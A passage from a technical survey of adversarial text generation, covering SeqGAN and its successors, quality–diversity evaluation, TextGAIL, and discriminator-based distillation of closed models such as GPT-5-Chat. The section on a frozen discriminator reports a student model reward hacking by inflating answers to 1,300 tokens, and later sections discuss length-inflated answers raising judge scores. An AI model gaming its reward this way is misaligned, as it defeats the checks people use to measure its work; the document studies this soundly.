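5. Retrain the discriminator on real sentences and an equal number of newly generated ones. Then return to step 3.

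The sampled completions, or rollouts, help locate mistakes. If a sentence starts well and then goes wrong, its score is low, but other completions of its opening may score well. The opening words then keep a high reward, and the reward drops at the word that spoiled the sentence. On average, the update is the same as if every word received the finished sentence's score, so rollouts only reduce noise in the update. They also require generating many extra sentences.

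The reward is the discriminator's probability D. With an ideal discriminator, the update therefore descends KL(p‖m), which penalises missing outputs only mildly.

Training was stable when the discriminator received new examples after each short round of generator training. When the generator took many steps between discriminator updates, it improved quickly at first, but the outdated discriminator then gave it misleading feedback.

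### A test that ignores coverage

Yu and colleagues tested SeqGAN on an artificial language defined by an LSTM with fixed random weights, so they knew the true distribution. This LSTM generated 10,000 training sequences of 20 tokens each. Each trained generator then generated 100,000 sequences, and the fixed LSTM computed their average −log p(y) per token, where lower is better. Random tokens scored 10.31, the likelihood-trained LSTM 9.04 and SeqGAN 8.74.

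Yu and colleagues reasoned that the fixed network acts like a human reader who knows the language and judges how natural each sample looks. But the score can be split into two parts:

−E_{y∼q}[log p(y)] = KL(q‖p) + H(q)

H(q) is the generator's entropy. Reverse KL alone is lowest when q = p, but adding the entropy moves the minimum to a generator that always writes the target's most probable sequence. In the earlier coin example, a generator that always produced all heads would score 15.2 bits, compared with 46.9 for a perfect imitation.

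*Adversarial Sub-sequence for Text Generation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2019) lists a score of 5.75 for true samples from the fixed network. A generator that scores lower writes sequences that are more probable than the target's typical output, so it can't be an exact imitation. SeqGAN and its baseline both scored well above 5.75, so SeqGAN's better score could come from closer imitation, lower entropy or both. The score alone isn't enough to tell which.

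The human evaluation had the same weakness, because judging poems individually shows little about how many different poems a generator can write. Seventy experts on Chinese poetry judged 60 poems and took 60% of the real ones to be written by people, compared with 54% of SeqGAN's and 42% of the likelihood model's.

### Successors and a measured loss of variety

Three papers from 2017 each changed one part of the training method. *Maximum-Likelihood Augmented Discrete Generative Adversarial Networks* introduced MaliGAN, which weights generated sentences by D/(1 − D), the forward-KL reward. This brings training closer to maximum likelihood.

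RankGAN, from *Adversarial Ranking for Language Generation* (2017), replaces the real-or-fake classifier with a model that ranks machine-written sentences against human-written ones. LeakGAN, from *Long Text Generation via Adversarial Training with Leaked Information* (2017), gives the generator the discriminator's internal features to guide it while it is still writing a sentence.

In *MaskGAN*, Fedus, Goodfellow and Dai (2018) trained a generator to fill in missing words. The discriminator scores each word using the surrounding text, and the generator's reward is the non-saturating log D. The generator can also generate text from scratch if every word is blank.

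The MaskGAN paper was one of the few early ones to measure lost variety. In generated film reviews, 88.2% of MaskGAN's four-word sequences were unique, compared with 91.9% for an ordinary language model and 92.6% for the same fill-in model trained by likelihood. (According to the text, these figures come from 10,000 film reviews, but according to the table's caption, they come from 1,000 news snippets.) Every complete sample was still unique, so the loss of variety was partial.

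Perplexity on real text, a second measurement, suggests a greater loss. It rises when a model gives real sentences very low probability. MaskGAN's perplexity ended at 400, while the language models that supplied its starting weights had scored 78 on news and 105.6 on film reviews.

Raters nevertheless preferred MaskGAN's samples to those of the likelihood-trained fill-in model, by 44% to 18% of comparisons on film reviews and 35% to 26% on news snippets. One would expect a mode-seeking objective to produce better individual samples and worse coverage. But a likelihood-trained model can produce the same combination without further training if sampling favors its more probable outputs.

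### Temperature and the quality–diversity curve

Sampling temperature, α, controls how cautiously a language model chooses words. At each position, the model's probability q(w) for a word w becomes

q_α(w) ∝ q(w)^(1/α)

A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. If three words have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, a temperature of 0.5 changes them to 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. As the temperature α approaches zero, the model always picks the most probable word, so it writes the same sentence every time. Temperatures above 1 make the choices more random.

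Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues (2018) argued in *Language GANs Falling Short* that earlier comparisons were unfair because they tested likelihood models only at a temperature of 1. Adversarial training lowers a generator's entropy, much as a lower temperature does, so the two models' outputs differed in variety. The table shows that lowering the temperature is enough to improve the score on SeqGAN's synthetic test.

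| Generator | Score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood, temperature 1 | 9.40 |
| SeqGAN | 8.74 |
| RankGAN | 8.25 |
| LeakGAN | 7.04 |
| True samples | 5.75 |
| Maximum likelihood, temperature 0.4 | 5.50 |
| Maximum likelihood, temperature 0.001 | 4.58 |

The model in the last row generates a single sequence over and over. It scores better than the target's own samples, even though it is a terrible imitation of the target.

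Caccia and colleagues sampled from every model at many temperatures and plotted quality against diversity, giving one curve per model. If one model's curve is better everywhere, that model writes better text at any given level of diversity. If the curves cross, the choice of model depends on how much diversity someone needs.

The experiments used three pairs of measures. On the synthetic data, quality was the score under the fixed network, and diversity was the likelihood that the generator gave to unseen true sequences. On EMNLP2017 News, a standard collection of news sentences, one comparison used BLEU and Self-BLEU. BLEU measures how many short word sequences in a sample also occur in real text. Self-BLEU measures how many occur in the generator's other samples, so a high value means repetition. The other comparison used two language-model scores. The ordinary score measures how well a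 model trained on real text predicts generated samples. The reverse score measures how well a model trained on generated samples predicts real text, which reveals when the samples lack variety.

A full search for every published GAN was impractical, so Caccia and colleagues combined the improvements from several papers into one GAN and tried 300 configurations of it. The likelihood model had one-sixth as many trials but still beat all the reinforcement-learning GANs along the whole curve, on both synthetic data and news. The only method to match it was cooperative training, whose objective is close to maximum likelihood, and it did so on the synthetic data.

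They also compared BLEU scores on news and on photo captions from the COCO dataset. The scores for the news GANs came from *Neural Text Generation* (2018), a survey by SeqGAN and LeakGAN researchers. The table shows the versions of both measures that count sequences of up to five words.

| Model | News, BLEU | News, Self-BLEU | Captions, BLEU | Captions, Self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.42 |
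| SeqGAN | 0.09 | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.49 |
| MaliGAN | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.44 |
| RankGAN | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.62 |
| LeakGAN | 0.27 | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.51 |
| Maximum likelihood | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.21 | 0.38 |

On captions, the likelihood model equals or beats every GAN on quality, and its output is less repetitive than any of theirs. On news, where its temperature was 0.8, it beats LeakGAN on both measures. SeqGAN's output is less repetitive than the likelihood model's but has a much lower BLEU, so it takes the temperature curves, not just these two points, to show that the likelihood model is better.

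Two observations help explain the result: the generator's entropy fell sharply as soon as adversarial training began, and the best GANs had the lowest learning rates and a lot of likelihood pretraining, so adversarial training had barely changed them. Caccia and colleagues concluded that exposure bias did less harm than the difficulty of training a GAN on text.

Temperature is an imperfect control because it changes each word's distribution separately, which isn't the same as sharpening the distribution over whole sentences. It makes the beginnings of sentences too predictable. Beam search and rejecting improbable samples need more computation but gave slightly better trade-offs than temperature, and the likelihood model still outperformed the generators trained against a discriminator when it used these methods.

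### Unreliable metrics and lucky seeds

BLEU was weak evidence for either side of the argument. In *On Accurate Evaluation of GANs for Language Generation*, Semeniuta, Severyn and Gelly (2018) simulated mode collapse by removing whole topics from a collection of real sentences. BLEU and Self-BLEU did not detect the loss, but the reverse language-model score and the Fréchet distance did. The Fréchet distance compares the averages and spreads of sentence vectors from the real and generated sets.

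BLEU also failed to detect obvious nonsense. One GAN generated phrases such as "a young woman is sitting on a into into" but scored 0.197, almost the same as the language model's 0.204. Their Fréchet distances differed much more, at 1.46 for the GAN and 0.27 for the language model.

Semeniuta and colleagues also found that GAN results varied widely with the random seed and the training settings, so a good result could be due to luck if a paper reported only its best run. They tried 100 configurations of each model, then retrained each model's best configuration seven times. The table compares the language model with two versions of SeqGAN, one that gives every word the score of the finished sentence and one that uses rollouts. People rated the sentences from 1 to 5, and real sentences averaged 4.27.

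| Measure | Language model | SeqGAN, whole-sentence score | SeqGAN, rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rating (higher is better) | 3.37 | 3.49 | 2.78 |
| Language-model score (lower is better) | 28.7 | 27.1 | 61.7 |
| Reverse language-model score (lower is better) | 80.3 | 94.6 | 106.6 |
| Fréchet distance (lower is better) | 0.273 | 0.316 | 0.348 |

The simpler SeqGAN did slightly better than the language model on individual sentences and worse on the two measures that also detect missing variety. Its lead in human ratings was smaller than the variation between its own runs. Rollouts made the results worse, although in theory they should only reduce noise. Giving the generator the discriminator's features, as LeakGAN does, didn't help.

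When the researchers chose settings by Fréchet distance, the best result came from the lowest learning rate, which in effect meant no adversarial training. They found no GAN convincingly better than the language model, but their conclusion was more cautious than that of Caccia and colleagues because they also didn't find the language model convincingly better than the simpler SeqGAN.

A temperature curve shows the whole trade-off, but people often want a single number. Montahaei, Alihosseini and Soleymani Baghshah (2019), in *Jointly Measuring Diversity and Quality in Text Generation Models*, proposed several that fall when either quality or variety is poor. MS-Jaccard counts how often each short word sequence g occurs per sentence in the real set, C_real(g), and in the generated set, C_gen(g). For sequences of a given length, the score is

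Σ min(C_real(g), C_gen(g)) / Σ max(C_real(g), C_gen(g))

The final value is the geometric mean over several phrase lengths. If the generator overuses a phrase, or never writes one that appears in real text, the denominator rises but the numerator does not.

On COCO captions, RankGAN scored higher than the likelihood model on BLEU (0.376 against 0.334) but lower on MS-Jaccard (0.147 against 0.210). Likelihood training also had the best joint scores on news and film reviews.

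For the synthetic test, Montahaei and colleagues used the Bhattacharyya distance, −log Σ √(p(x)q(x)), which is zero only when the distributions agree. SeqGAN beat the likelihood model on the original score, 163.2 to 167.0 for a whole sequence (lower is better), but it was farther from the target, 10.1 against 7.1. The original score therefore ranked the two models in the wrong order. Neither model was close to the target. A distance of 7.1 means that the sum inside the logarithm is about 0.0008, where a perfect match would give 1.

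### ScratchGAN

Most GANs in these comparisons began with likelihood pretraining and changed little afterwards, so they gave little evidence of what adversarial training could do by itself. In *Training Language GANs from Scratch*, de Masson d'Autume, Rosca and colleagues (2019) removed the pretraining. They argued that a learned discriminator could generalise and give useful feedback on sentences absent from the training data, whereas maximum likelihood trains only on the examples in it.

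A generator that starts with random weights writes random words, which a whole-sentence discriminator rejects with near certainty, so the generator learns almost nothing. ScratchGAN's discriminator instead scores the text after every word, and the generator receives a reward of 2D − 1, where D is that score. Large batches of 512 or 768 sentences reduce the noise in the policy gradient, and several kinds of regularisation keep the discriminator from memorising real sentences. In tests that added these parts one at a time, the larger batches helped most. The networks still used word vectors from an earlier model, so they were not entirely untrained.

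ScratchGAN trained stably across 50 random seeds on news data. No run diverged or collapsed, and the Fréchet distance averaged 0.018 with a standard deviation of 0.0008. The best ScratchGAN reached 0.015, while a version of SeqGAN without pretraining reached 0.084. This is strong evidence that text GANs don't have to be as unstable as earlier ones were.

The comparison with likelihood training was less clear. ScratchGAN had a slightly better Fréchet distance on news and on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia text. But the comparison favoured ScratchGAN, because the researchers used that distance to choose which version of ScratchGAN to keep and used perplexity to choose the likelihood model. The language-model scores suggested that the likelihood model's samples were more varied.

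On real news text, ScratchGAN's perplexity was 154, compared with 42 for the likelihood model, so its geometric average probability per real word was about 3.7 times lower. The difference in forward KL is log(154/42), or 1.3 nats per word, and over a 27-word sentence the probabilities differ by a factor of about 10^15. As de Masson d'Autume and colleagues point out, perplexity favours the model trained to minimise it. Even so, a gap this large means the GAN gave far too little probability to much of the real text.

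"Training Language GANs from Scratch" concluded that ScratchGAN gave up some local correctness for slightly better overall meaning, and that it still needed more variety and better grammar. Many samples were barely readable. The likelihood model's samples had similar faults because both networks were small.

The survey *Neural Language Generation* (2020) reported that adversarial learning still hurt performance, for reasons including unstable training and weak feedback from the discriminator.

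### TextGAIL

In *TextGAIL*, Wu, Li and Yu (2020) suspected that the discriminators were the main problem, because a small network trained from random weights learns too little about language to give reliable feedback. They started both networks from pretrained models, using GPT-2 with 117 million parameters as the generator and RoBERTa, a text-reading model with 125 million, as the discriminator.

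Pretraining was not enough by itself. SeqGAN's method diverged when applied to the pretrained models, so TextGAIL made three further changes:

- The discriminator compares a real and a generated answer to the same prompt. If their scores are s_r and s_g, the reward is e^(s_g) / (e^(s_r) + e^(s_g)), the estimated probability that the generated answer is the real one. The discriminator's loss has the same form as the Bradley–Terry loss.
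- PPO, a policy-gradient method that clips updates as GRPO does, keeps each change to the generator small.
- At first, 30% of the examples in the generator's updates are human-written answers with a fixed high reward, and this share falls during training. Rewarding real text has much the same effect as adding a likelihood loss.

TextGAIL compared its generator with the same GPT-2 model trained by likelihood, using four tasks. Two tasks, writing COCO captions and writing news sentences, had no prompt. The others were CommonGEN, which asks for a sentence containing three given words, and ROCStories, which asks for the last sentence of a short story. For each task, five people judged each of 100 pairs of outputs. Unlike earlier baselines, the likelihood model had the benefit of cautious sampling, with a temperature of 0.8 and the least likely words excluded.

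| Task | Preferred TextGAIL | No preference | Preferred likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO captions | 31.2% | 41.2% | 27.6% |
| News | 44.2% | 11.6% | 44.2% |
| CommonGEN | 59.6% | 5.8% | 34.6% |
| ROCStories | 60.5% | 16.1% | 23.4% |

The differences were statistically significant only on the two prompted tasks. A prompt gives the discriminator something specific to check, such as whether the ending fits the story. Wu and colleagues also suggest that people struggle to choose consistently between two unrelated sentences.

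The text also became more varied. With beam search, BLEU on CommonGEN rose slightly, and the share of distinct word pairs rose from 8.7% to 10.0%. That share is calculated across answers to different prompts, so the increase means the model relied less on stock phrases. It doesn't measure how many different endings the model could write for one story.

The discriminator had also learned something about meaning. On a test of choosing which of two endings makes sense, it was right 79.1% of the time without training on the test's examples, compared with 69.6% for the likelihood-trained GPT-2 and 51.2% for a discriminator that started from random weights.

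On CommonGEN, perplexity was 14.9 for the full method, 111 without PPO and 133 without the human-written answers. Replacing the paired discriminator with an ordinary one lowered BLEU from 16.2 to 13.7. The adversarial signal improved on likelihood training only when the generator also continued to train on real text, so it is unclear how much a discriminator could achieve alone. Outputs averaged only 11 words on both prompted tasks, and the advantage disappeared on news, where sentences were longer.

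### What carries over to larger generators

Adversarial training returned in 2025 with much larger language models, and the older results don't show whether it works at that scale. Most of the earlier generators were LSTMs with vocabularies of a few thousand words, writing single sentences without a prompt. They failed largely because of noisy gradients, uninformative discriminators and samples too poor to learn from. A large pretrained generator already writes fluent answers, and a discriminator pretrained the same way has already learned the patterns of the language. TextGAIL gives some evidence that pretraining both networks helps, but its 117 million parameters make it tiny by current standards. Likelihood training also improves with scale, so the baseline becomes harder to beat.

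The criticism of the early evaluations applies at any model size, because a generator that loses entropy can score better on one sample per prompt without coming closer to the target. A fair test therefore has to tune the likelihood-trained model's temperature, compare the models at equal variety, and repeat the training with several seeds.

Lowering the temperature also can't correct a model's ranking of answers. If the model ranks a poor answer above a good one, a lower temperature makes the poor answer even more common. Training against a discriminator can, in principle, reverse that ranking, because the discriminator learns from target samples. The small GANs seldom showed such a gain, and TextGAIL's results on prompted tasks are the best sign from this period that it is possible.

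## Imitating a teacher model from its text alone

Companies that sell access to large language models usually return only text. Anyone training a smaller model to answer like GPT-5-Chat can send prompts to GPT-5-Chat and save its answers, but can't see their probabilities. GPT-5-Chat is the teacher, and its distribution over answers is the target distribution, p(y|x), where x is the prompt and y the answer. The smaller model, called the student, is the generator, q(y|x).

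The missing probabilities are a bigger problem for reverse KL than for forward KL. Text alone isn't enough to compute either value, but maximising the likelihood of the teacher's saved answers still minimises forward KL. Kim and Rush introduced this method in 2016 as sequence-level knowledge distillation, or SeqKD. It is ordinary supervised training on the teacher's responses and is still the standard way to imitate a closed model. Like other likelihood training, it leaves the student open to exposure bias.

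Reverse KL requires the teacher's probability for each answer the student writes. A developer can't get this probability from the teacher's saved answers, because a 300-word answer from the student will almost never appear among them word for word. If the teacher has open weights, the developer can run the student's answer through it and read the probability of each token, but this is difficult when the two models split text into different tokens.

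### Generative adversarial distillation

Ye and colleagues replace the missing probabilities with a discriminator, in a method they call generative adversarial distillation (GAD). An optimal discriminator trained with the Bradley–Terry loss gives the log density ratio between teacher and student, up to a constant for each prompt, so in theory its score is the reward for reverse KL. Training takes three passes through the data, one for warmup and two for the adversarial game:

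1. Warm up both models. The student trains on the teacher's answers, as in SeqKD, while the discriminator learns to score the teacher's answer above the student's answer to the same prompt.
2. Let the student write eight answers to each prompt in a new batch.
3. Score the eight answers with the discriminator, convert the scores into GRPO advantages and update the student.
4. Pair each of the eight answers with the saved teacher answer, and update the discriminator with the Bradley–Terry loss averaged over the eight pairs.
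5. Return to step 2.

The discriminator starts as a copy of the student with one extra output layer, which turns the network's internal state at the last token into a single number. Training reuses the teacher's saved answers, so it never has to query the teacher again.

The data contain only one teacher answer per prompt, which limits what the discriminator can learn. Suppose the teacher, asked to name a cat, says "Luna" half the time and "Milo" the other half. The data for that prompt include only one of these names and don't show that the other is equally common. The discriminator can only generalise from the answers to other prompts. It may learn the teacher's tone, structure and level of detail this way, but it gets little direct evidence of how varied the answers to one prompt should be.

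### Scores against SeqKD

The training data were 200,000 prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M-Clean, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and GPT-5-Chat's answers to them. The students were five open-weight models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters. SeqKD, like GAD, made three passes through the data, and Ye and colleagues tried two learning rates for each method. Training the largest student with GAD took about 30 hours on 16 H100 processors.

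GPT-4o, the judge, wrote a reference answer to each test prompt, then marked both the student's answer and the reference from 1 to 10. The score is the student's mark as a percentage of the sum of the two marks, so 50 means the marks are equal. If the reference gets an 8, one point of score corresponds to about a third of a mark. The table shows scores on 500 unseen LMSYS prompts and the average over three other test sets (Dolly, SelfInst and Vicuna).

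| Student | LMSYS, before | LMSYS, SeqKD | LMSYS, GAD | Others, before | Others, SeqKD | Others, GAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 45.8 | 47.5 | 48.9 | 46.0 | 46.2 | 47.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.7 | 49.2 | 50.8 | 48.3 | 48.3 | 50.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 50.0 | 50.6 | 52.1 | 49.5 | 49.1 | 51.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 44.0 | 47.6 | 48.1 | 46.6 | 47.4 | 48.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.9 | 49.7 | 50.3 | 47.6 | 48.4 | 49.5 |

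GAD beat SeqKD for every student on all four test sets. The difference is clearest for the Qwen models on three of them, where SeqKD brought almost no improvement and made the 14B model slightly worse. Ye and colleagues attribute this to reinforcement learning generalising better than supervised training.

Human annotators also compared three of the GAD students with their SeqKD counterparts and with the original models. In almost every comparison, they preferred the GAD answer more than half the time and the other answer less than 30% of the time.

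GAD also works when the teacher is open but uses a different tokenizer from the student. With Qwen2.5-14B as the teacher and two Llama models as students, GAD beat SeqKD in seven of eight comparisons, although five of those wins were by 0.6 points or less.

However, these scores measure how good the answers look to a judge, not how closely they match the teacher's. The teacher, GPT-5-Chat, scored 51.7 on LMSYS and 49.8 on the other sets. The 14B GAD student scored higher, whereas a perfect copy would have scored the same.

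SeqKD's 14B student shared more short word sequences with the teacher than the GAD student did. Ye and colleagues interpret this as SeqKD memorising local wording while GAD learns the teacher's overall style. That may be right, but word overlap is also evidence of imitation, and they report no separate measure of overall style that would settle the question.

### Warmup, loss and discriminator size

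The ablations suggest that GAD depends on keeping the two models evenly matched. For comparison, SeqKD scored 49.2 and 48.3 with the 7B student, and 47.5 and 46.2 with the 3B student.

| Student | Version of GAD | LMSYS | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | Full method | 50.8 | 50.0 |
| 7B | No student warmup | 49.7 | 49.7 |
| 7B | No discriminator warmup | 49.0 | 47.7 |
| 7B | 14B discriminator | 50.5 | 49.9 |
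| 3B | Full method | 48.9 | 47.9 |
| 3B | Ordinary classifier loss | 47.9 | 46.4 |
| 3B | 7B discriminator | 47.8 | 46.9 |

Skipping the discriminator's warmup removed the whole advantage over SeqKD. The student had already trained on the teacher's answers, but the discriminator hadn't been trained to distinguish them from the student's, and the student hardly improved from there. Skipping the student's warmup caused the opposite imbalance, because the discriminator could easily tell the two models' answers apart. A larger discriminator didn't help either.

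The Bradley–Terry loss beat the ordinary classifier loss by 1.0 and 1.5 points. The optimal scores are equivalent under both losses, so the advantage must come from how training works in practice or from chance, as with the paired loss for images.

### A frozen discriminator and reward hacking

Most reinforcement learning from human feedback uses a reward model that stays fixed while the language model trains. To test whether GAD could also work with a fixed reward model, Ye and colleagues trained a student with SeqKD for one epoch, froze it, and trained a discriminator on the student's answers for two epochs. They then froze the discriminator and used its score as the reward.

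After about 300 steps, the student began reward hacking. Its answers grew to as many as 1,300 tokens, about four times the teacher's average, and no longer resembled the teacher's. This probably happened because the discriminator had been trained only on student answers of ordinary length, so it had not learned to give very long ones a low score. In GAD, such answers would become negatives in the next discriminator update, and the student trained with GAD remained stable throughout its run.

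### Mode-seeking in a toy test

Ye and colleagues argue that GAD works better because it is mode-seeking. They support this with a small simulation in which the teacher is a mixture of bell curves over outputs numbered 0 to 9, and the student can represent only a single bell curve. Both methods use samples from the teacher but not its probabilities. The SeqKD student spread its probability over all the outputs, including those between the modes. The GAD student, trained with REINFORCE, concentrated its probability on modes it could reach.

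The simulation uses a learned discriminator and a policy gradient, and it reproduces the standard contrast between forward and reverse KL. This is a useful check on the theory, but Ye and colleagues only inferred that the language models behave the same way. They did not measure how many kinds of answer each student could give to a prompt, or which of the teacher's answers it had stopped producing.

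The inference is also uncertain because the toy student has to choose between modes, while a language model with billions of parameters can give several kinds of answer to the same prompt. Such a model is still too small to match GPT-5-Chat in everything, so reverse KL may well make it lose some of the teacher's behaviour, but the simulation can't show which behaviour or how much. A student could also lose variety because it rarely samples some answers, as the earlier GANs did.

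### Longer answers and selected checkpoints

The GAD students produced longer answers than their teacher, GPT-5-Chat. On LMSYS prompts, the teacher averaged 329 tokens, and all five GAD students exceeded that by between 13% and 33%. The 14B student averaged 322 tokens before distillation, 319 after SeqKD and 439 after GAD. On Dolly, where the teacher's answers were short, the 14B GAD student produced 263 tokens to the teacher's 149.

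Length could have raised the scores directly. The judge was told to mark answers on helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail, and a longer answer has more room for detail. Human annotators may have favoured longer answers for the same reason. Ye and colleagues attribute the lengths to GAD preserving the original model's length distribution. That explanation fits the Vicuna questions, where the 14B model averaged 475 tokens before training and 500 after, but not the LMSYS prompts, where its answers became 36% longer.

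The extra length is also a failure of imitation. An optimal discriminator would give lower scores to answers whose length the student produces too often, and length should be easy to detect. So either the discriminator did not penalise the excess enough, or the student had not yet adapted by the reported checkpoint.

Ye and colleagues saved each model every 50 steps and, among the checkpoints whose answer length was in an acceptable range, reported the one with the highest GPT-4o score. Picking the best of many noisy scores makes a result look better than it would on fresh prompts. They applied the same rule in every experiment, so it doesn't automatically favour GAD, but it would if GAD's scores varied more between checkpoints than the other methods' scores did. The length condition suggests that some checkpoints produced overly long answers.

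### How the comparison held up in reruns

Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues retrained both methods as baselines for *Persistent Negatives*, using the GPT-5-Chat answers that Ye and colleagues released. They replaced GPT-4o with three other judges. The table gives the average over the same four test sets. Its last column shows the *Persistent Negatives* method, which also trains the discriminator on the student's past answers.

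| Student | Judge | SeqKD | GAD | GAD with past negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-72B | 48.2 | 48.7 | 49.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3.5-27B | 42.5 | 42.6 | 43.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-3-27B | 43.2 | 45.1 | 47.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-72B | 47.0 | 48.1 | 49.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-27B | 39.2 | 41.6 | 42.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-27B | 41.4 | 43.1 | 45.1 |

GAD's lead over SeqKD ranged from 0.1 to 2.4 points. In the original results, it averaged about 1.7 points over the four test sets for the Qwen student and 1.0 for the Llama student. In the rerun, the Llama student had the larger lead under two of the three judges. The direction of the effect is therefore fairly reliable, but since the judges marked the same answers, its size depends heavily on the judge.

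GAD's advantage over SeqKD was less consistent with smaller students. *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (Cui, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on students with 1 to 3 billion parameters, using Qwen2.5-72B as the judge. With GPT-5-Chat as the teacher, GAD beat SeqKD on LMSYS by 1.4, 0.6 and 0.5 points for three students and lost by 0.5 for the smallest, Llama-3.2-1B. For three of the four students, GAD's answers beat the reference outright less often than SeqKD's did. GAD did better when the teacher was Doubao-Seed-2.0, whose answers were longer and more structured.

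Both reruns used greedy decoding, in which the student always picks its most probable next word. If GAD had only sharpened the SeqKD model's word probabilities, as lowering the temperature does, the student would have written the same answers as the SeqKD model, so GAD must have changed how the model ranks words. The small text GANs seldom did better than lowering the temperature.

In the second rerun, Cui and colleagues modified GAD, which shortened a 1.5B student's answers from 396 tokens to 336, close to the teacher's 329, and raised its score from 46.1 to 47.4. SeqKD scored 45.4, so a student trained against a discriminator doesn't need unusually long answers to beat it. They report the same pattern for a 3B student, but their answer lengths for its baselines match Ye and colleagues' published figures to the decimal, so those lengths may not describe the retrained models. Neither result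 shows how much of the original GAD's lead came from length.

GAD improved performance on competition mathematics only slightly. Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, used it to train a 4B student on answers from GPT-5.2. The student's accuracy on the 2024 problems from AIME, an American high-school competition, rose from 24.2% to 27.5%. Methods in which the teacher also graded the student's answers reached 61.6% to 65.0%.

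A discriminator can often recognise the teacher's text by its style without checking whether the mathematics is right, and its score is then a poor guide to which of the student's attempts is correct. The warmup ablation suggests that the student may also start too far from the teacher, which makes the discriminator's task too easy for its feedback to be useful.

None of these results shows that the adversarial game itself is necessary, and SODA, which has no discriminator, challenges GAD on that point.

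### Training the discriminator on past answers

GAD trains its discriminator only on the student's latest answers. If the student stops giving a certain kind of bad answer, that kind disappears from the discriminator's training data, and the discriminator may become worse at detecting it. The student can then start giving that kind of answer again. The GAN that kept moving around a ring of eight bell curves was an extreme case of the same problem.

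Ma and colleagues therefore keep a pool of 4,096 recent comparisons, each with its prompt, the teacher's answer and a past student answer. The pool covers about 16 training steps. Once the pool is full, half of every discriminator batch comes from it, without changing the batch size. The student still trains only on its newest answers.

The change alters what the discriminator estimates. If h is the distribution of past answers, the optimal score becomes log p − log(½q + ½h), plus a constant. Ma and colleagues illustrate this with two possible answers:

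- The teacher gives A 80% of the time and B 20%.
- The current student does the reverse, giving A 20% of the time and B 80%.
- The answers in the pool are evenly split.

With only current negatives, the reward for A exceeds the reward for B by log 16, or 2.77. With the pool, the negatives are 35% A and 65% B, and the gap falls to 2.01. The reward still favours A but depends less on the latest version of the student.

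GRPO's normalisation cancels this change when a group has only two distinct scores, so the pool affects the student only if it changes the order or relative spacing of the scores. To check whether it does, Ma and colleagues used the final discriminators from both methods to score the same answers to 128 unseen prompts. The rank correlation within each group of eight answers averaged 0.80, so the two discriminators often agreed but did not give GRPO the same signal.

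Old negatives also introduce a bias. Suppose the student in the example has reached the correct 80–20 split while the pool is still evenly divided. The reward for A would exceed the reward for B by 0.77, so training would push the student past the target. A pool that covers only 16 steps should keep this error small. Ma and colleagues prove that the pool makes the reward more accurate if it reduces the noise in the discriminator's estimates by more than the squared bias it adds, but experiments are needed to tell whether that condition holds.

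The pool raised the average score by 1.0 to 2.0 points over GAD, and its point estimates were higher in all 24 combinations of student, judge and test set. These comparisons are far from independent because they share prompts and answers. However, the researchers trained each student with three random seeds and paired the runs so that both methods started from the same warmup.

The discriminator also became steadier. In one run of 748 updates, the standard deviation of its accuracy fell from 0.087 to 0.068, and its accuracy dropped below 50% once, compared with six times under GAD.

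On average, the discriminator picked out the teacher's answer in about 90% of pairs under both methods. The students improved, but they never came close to the game's equilibrium, where their answers would be indistinguishable from the teacher's. If the total variation distance between the student's and teacher's distributions is t, a discriminator can be right on at most 1 − (1 − t)²/2 of pairs. GAD's accuracy of 89.4% therefore implies an average distance of at least 0.54, where 1 means no overlap. The true distance may be somewhat smaller if the discriminator recognised particular teacher answers from earlier training.

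### When all the student's answers score alike

Cui and colleagues point out that GRPO compares the student's answers with one another, while the discriminator only learns to compare them with the teacher's. If the teacher's score and the average student score are fixed, the Bradley–Terry loss is smallest when all eight student answers get the same score. This follows from Jensen's inequality because the loss is convex in each student score.

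This seems to contradict the theorem that the optimal score is the log density ratio, which varies between answers. The theorem assumes that teacher and student can give the same answers, so raising the score of a teacher answer also raises the score of an identical student answer. With one saved teacher answer per prompt, the student almost never gives an identical answer. The teacher answer's effect on the student's scores then depends on how the network generalises between similar answers, and the loss itself does little to preserve differences between the scores of the student's eight answers.

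With a 3B student, about 8.5% of GAD's groups were flat, meaning that the spread of their scores was less than 15% of the standard deviation across all scores at that step. This share hardly changed during training. GRPO's normalisation magnifies the discriminator's errors in these groups.

The proposed remedy adds a small penalty to the discriminator's loss. The penalty compares each group's eight sorted scores with a bell-curve pattern whose points lie about 0.16, 0.49, 0.89 and 1.53 on either side of the group's mean. The method also standardises the scores before GRPO computes the advantages, then exaggerates the larger differences by raising each score's absolute value to the power 1.5 and keeping its sign. The share of flat groups fell to under 2%, and every remaining flat group consisted of eight identical answers. The four students scored 1.3 to 2.6 points higher on LMSYS than with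 GAD, and ten human volunteers also preferred the new answers.

If the student ever matched the teacher, an optimal discriminator would in theory score all answers equally, but the penalty would still force the scores apart. This matters little for now because current students are far from matching the teacher, as discriminators are still right about 90% of the time.

### A fixed discriminator beside a pass/fail reward

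A frozen discriminator can be useful if it is only a small part of the reward. Qian, An and colleagues (2025), in *AAPA*, trained students to follow instructions that a program can check, such as a required format. An answer gets a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. Their method adds a small term based on POLAR, an existing model that estimates whether two answers are likely to come from the same source. POLAR compares the student's answer with a saved answer from a much larger model, Qwen3-235B, and returns a number r. The extra term is

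1 − 8(σ(r) − ½)²

where σ squashes r into the range from 0 to 1. The term is highest, at 1, when r is zero, and approaches −1 when r is large in either direction.

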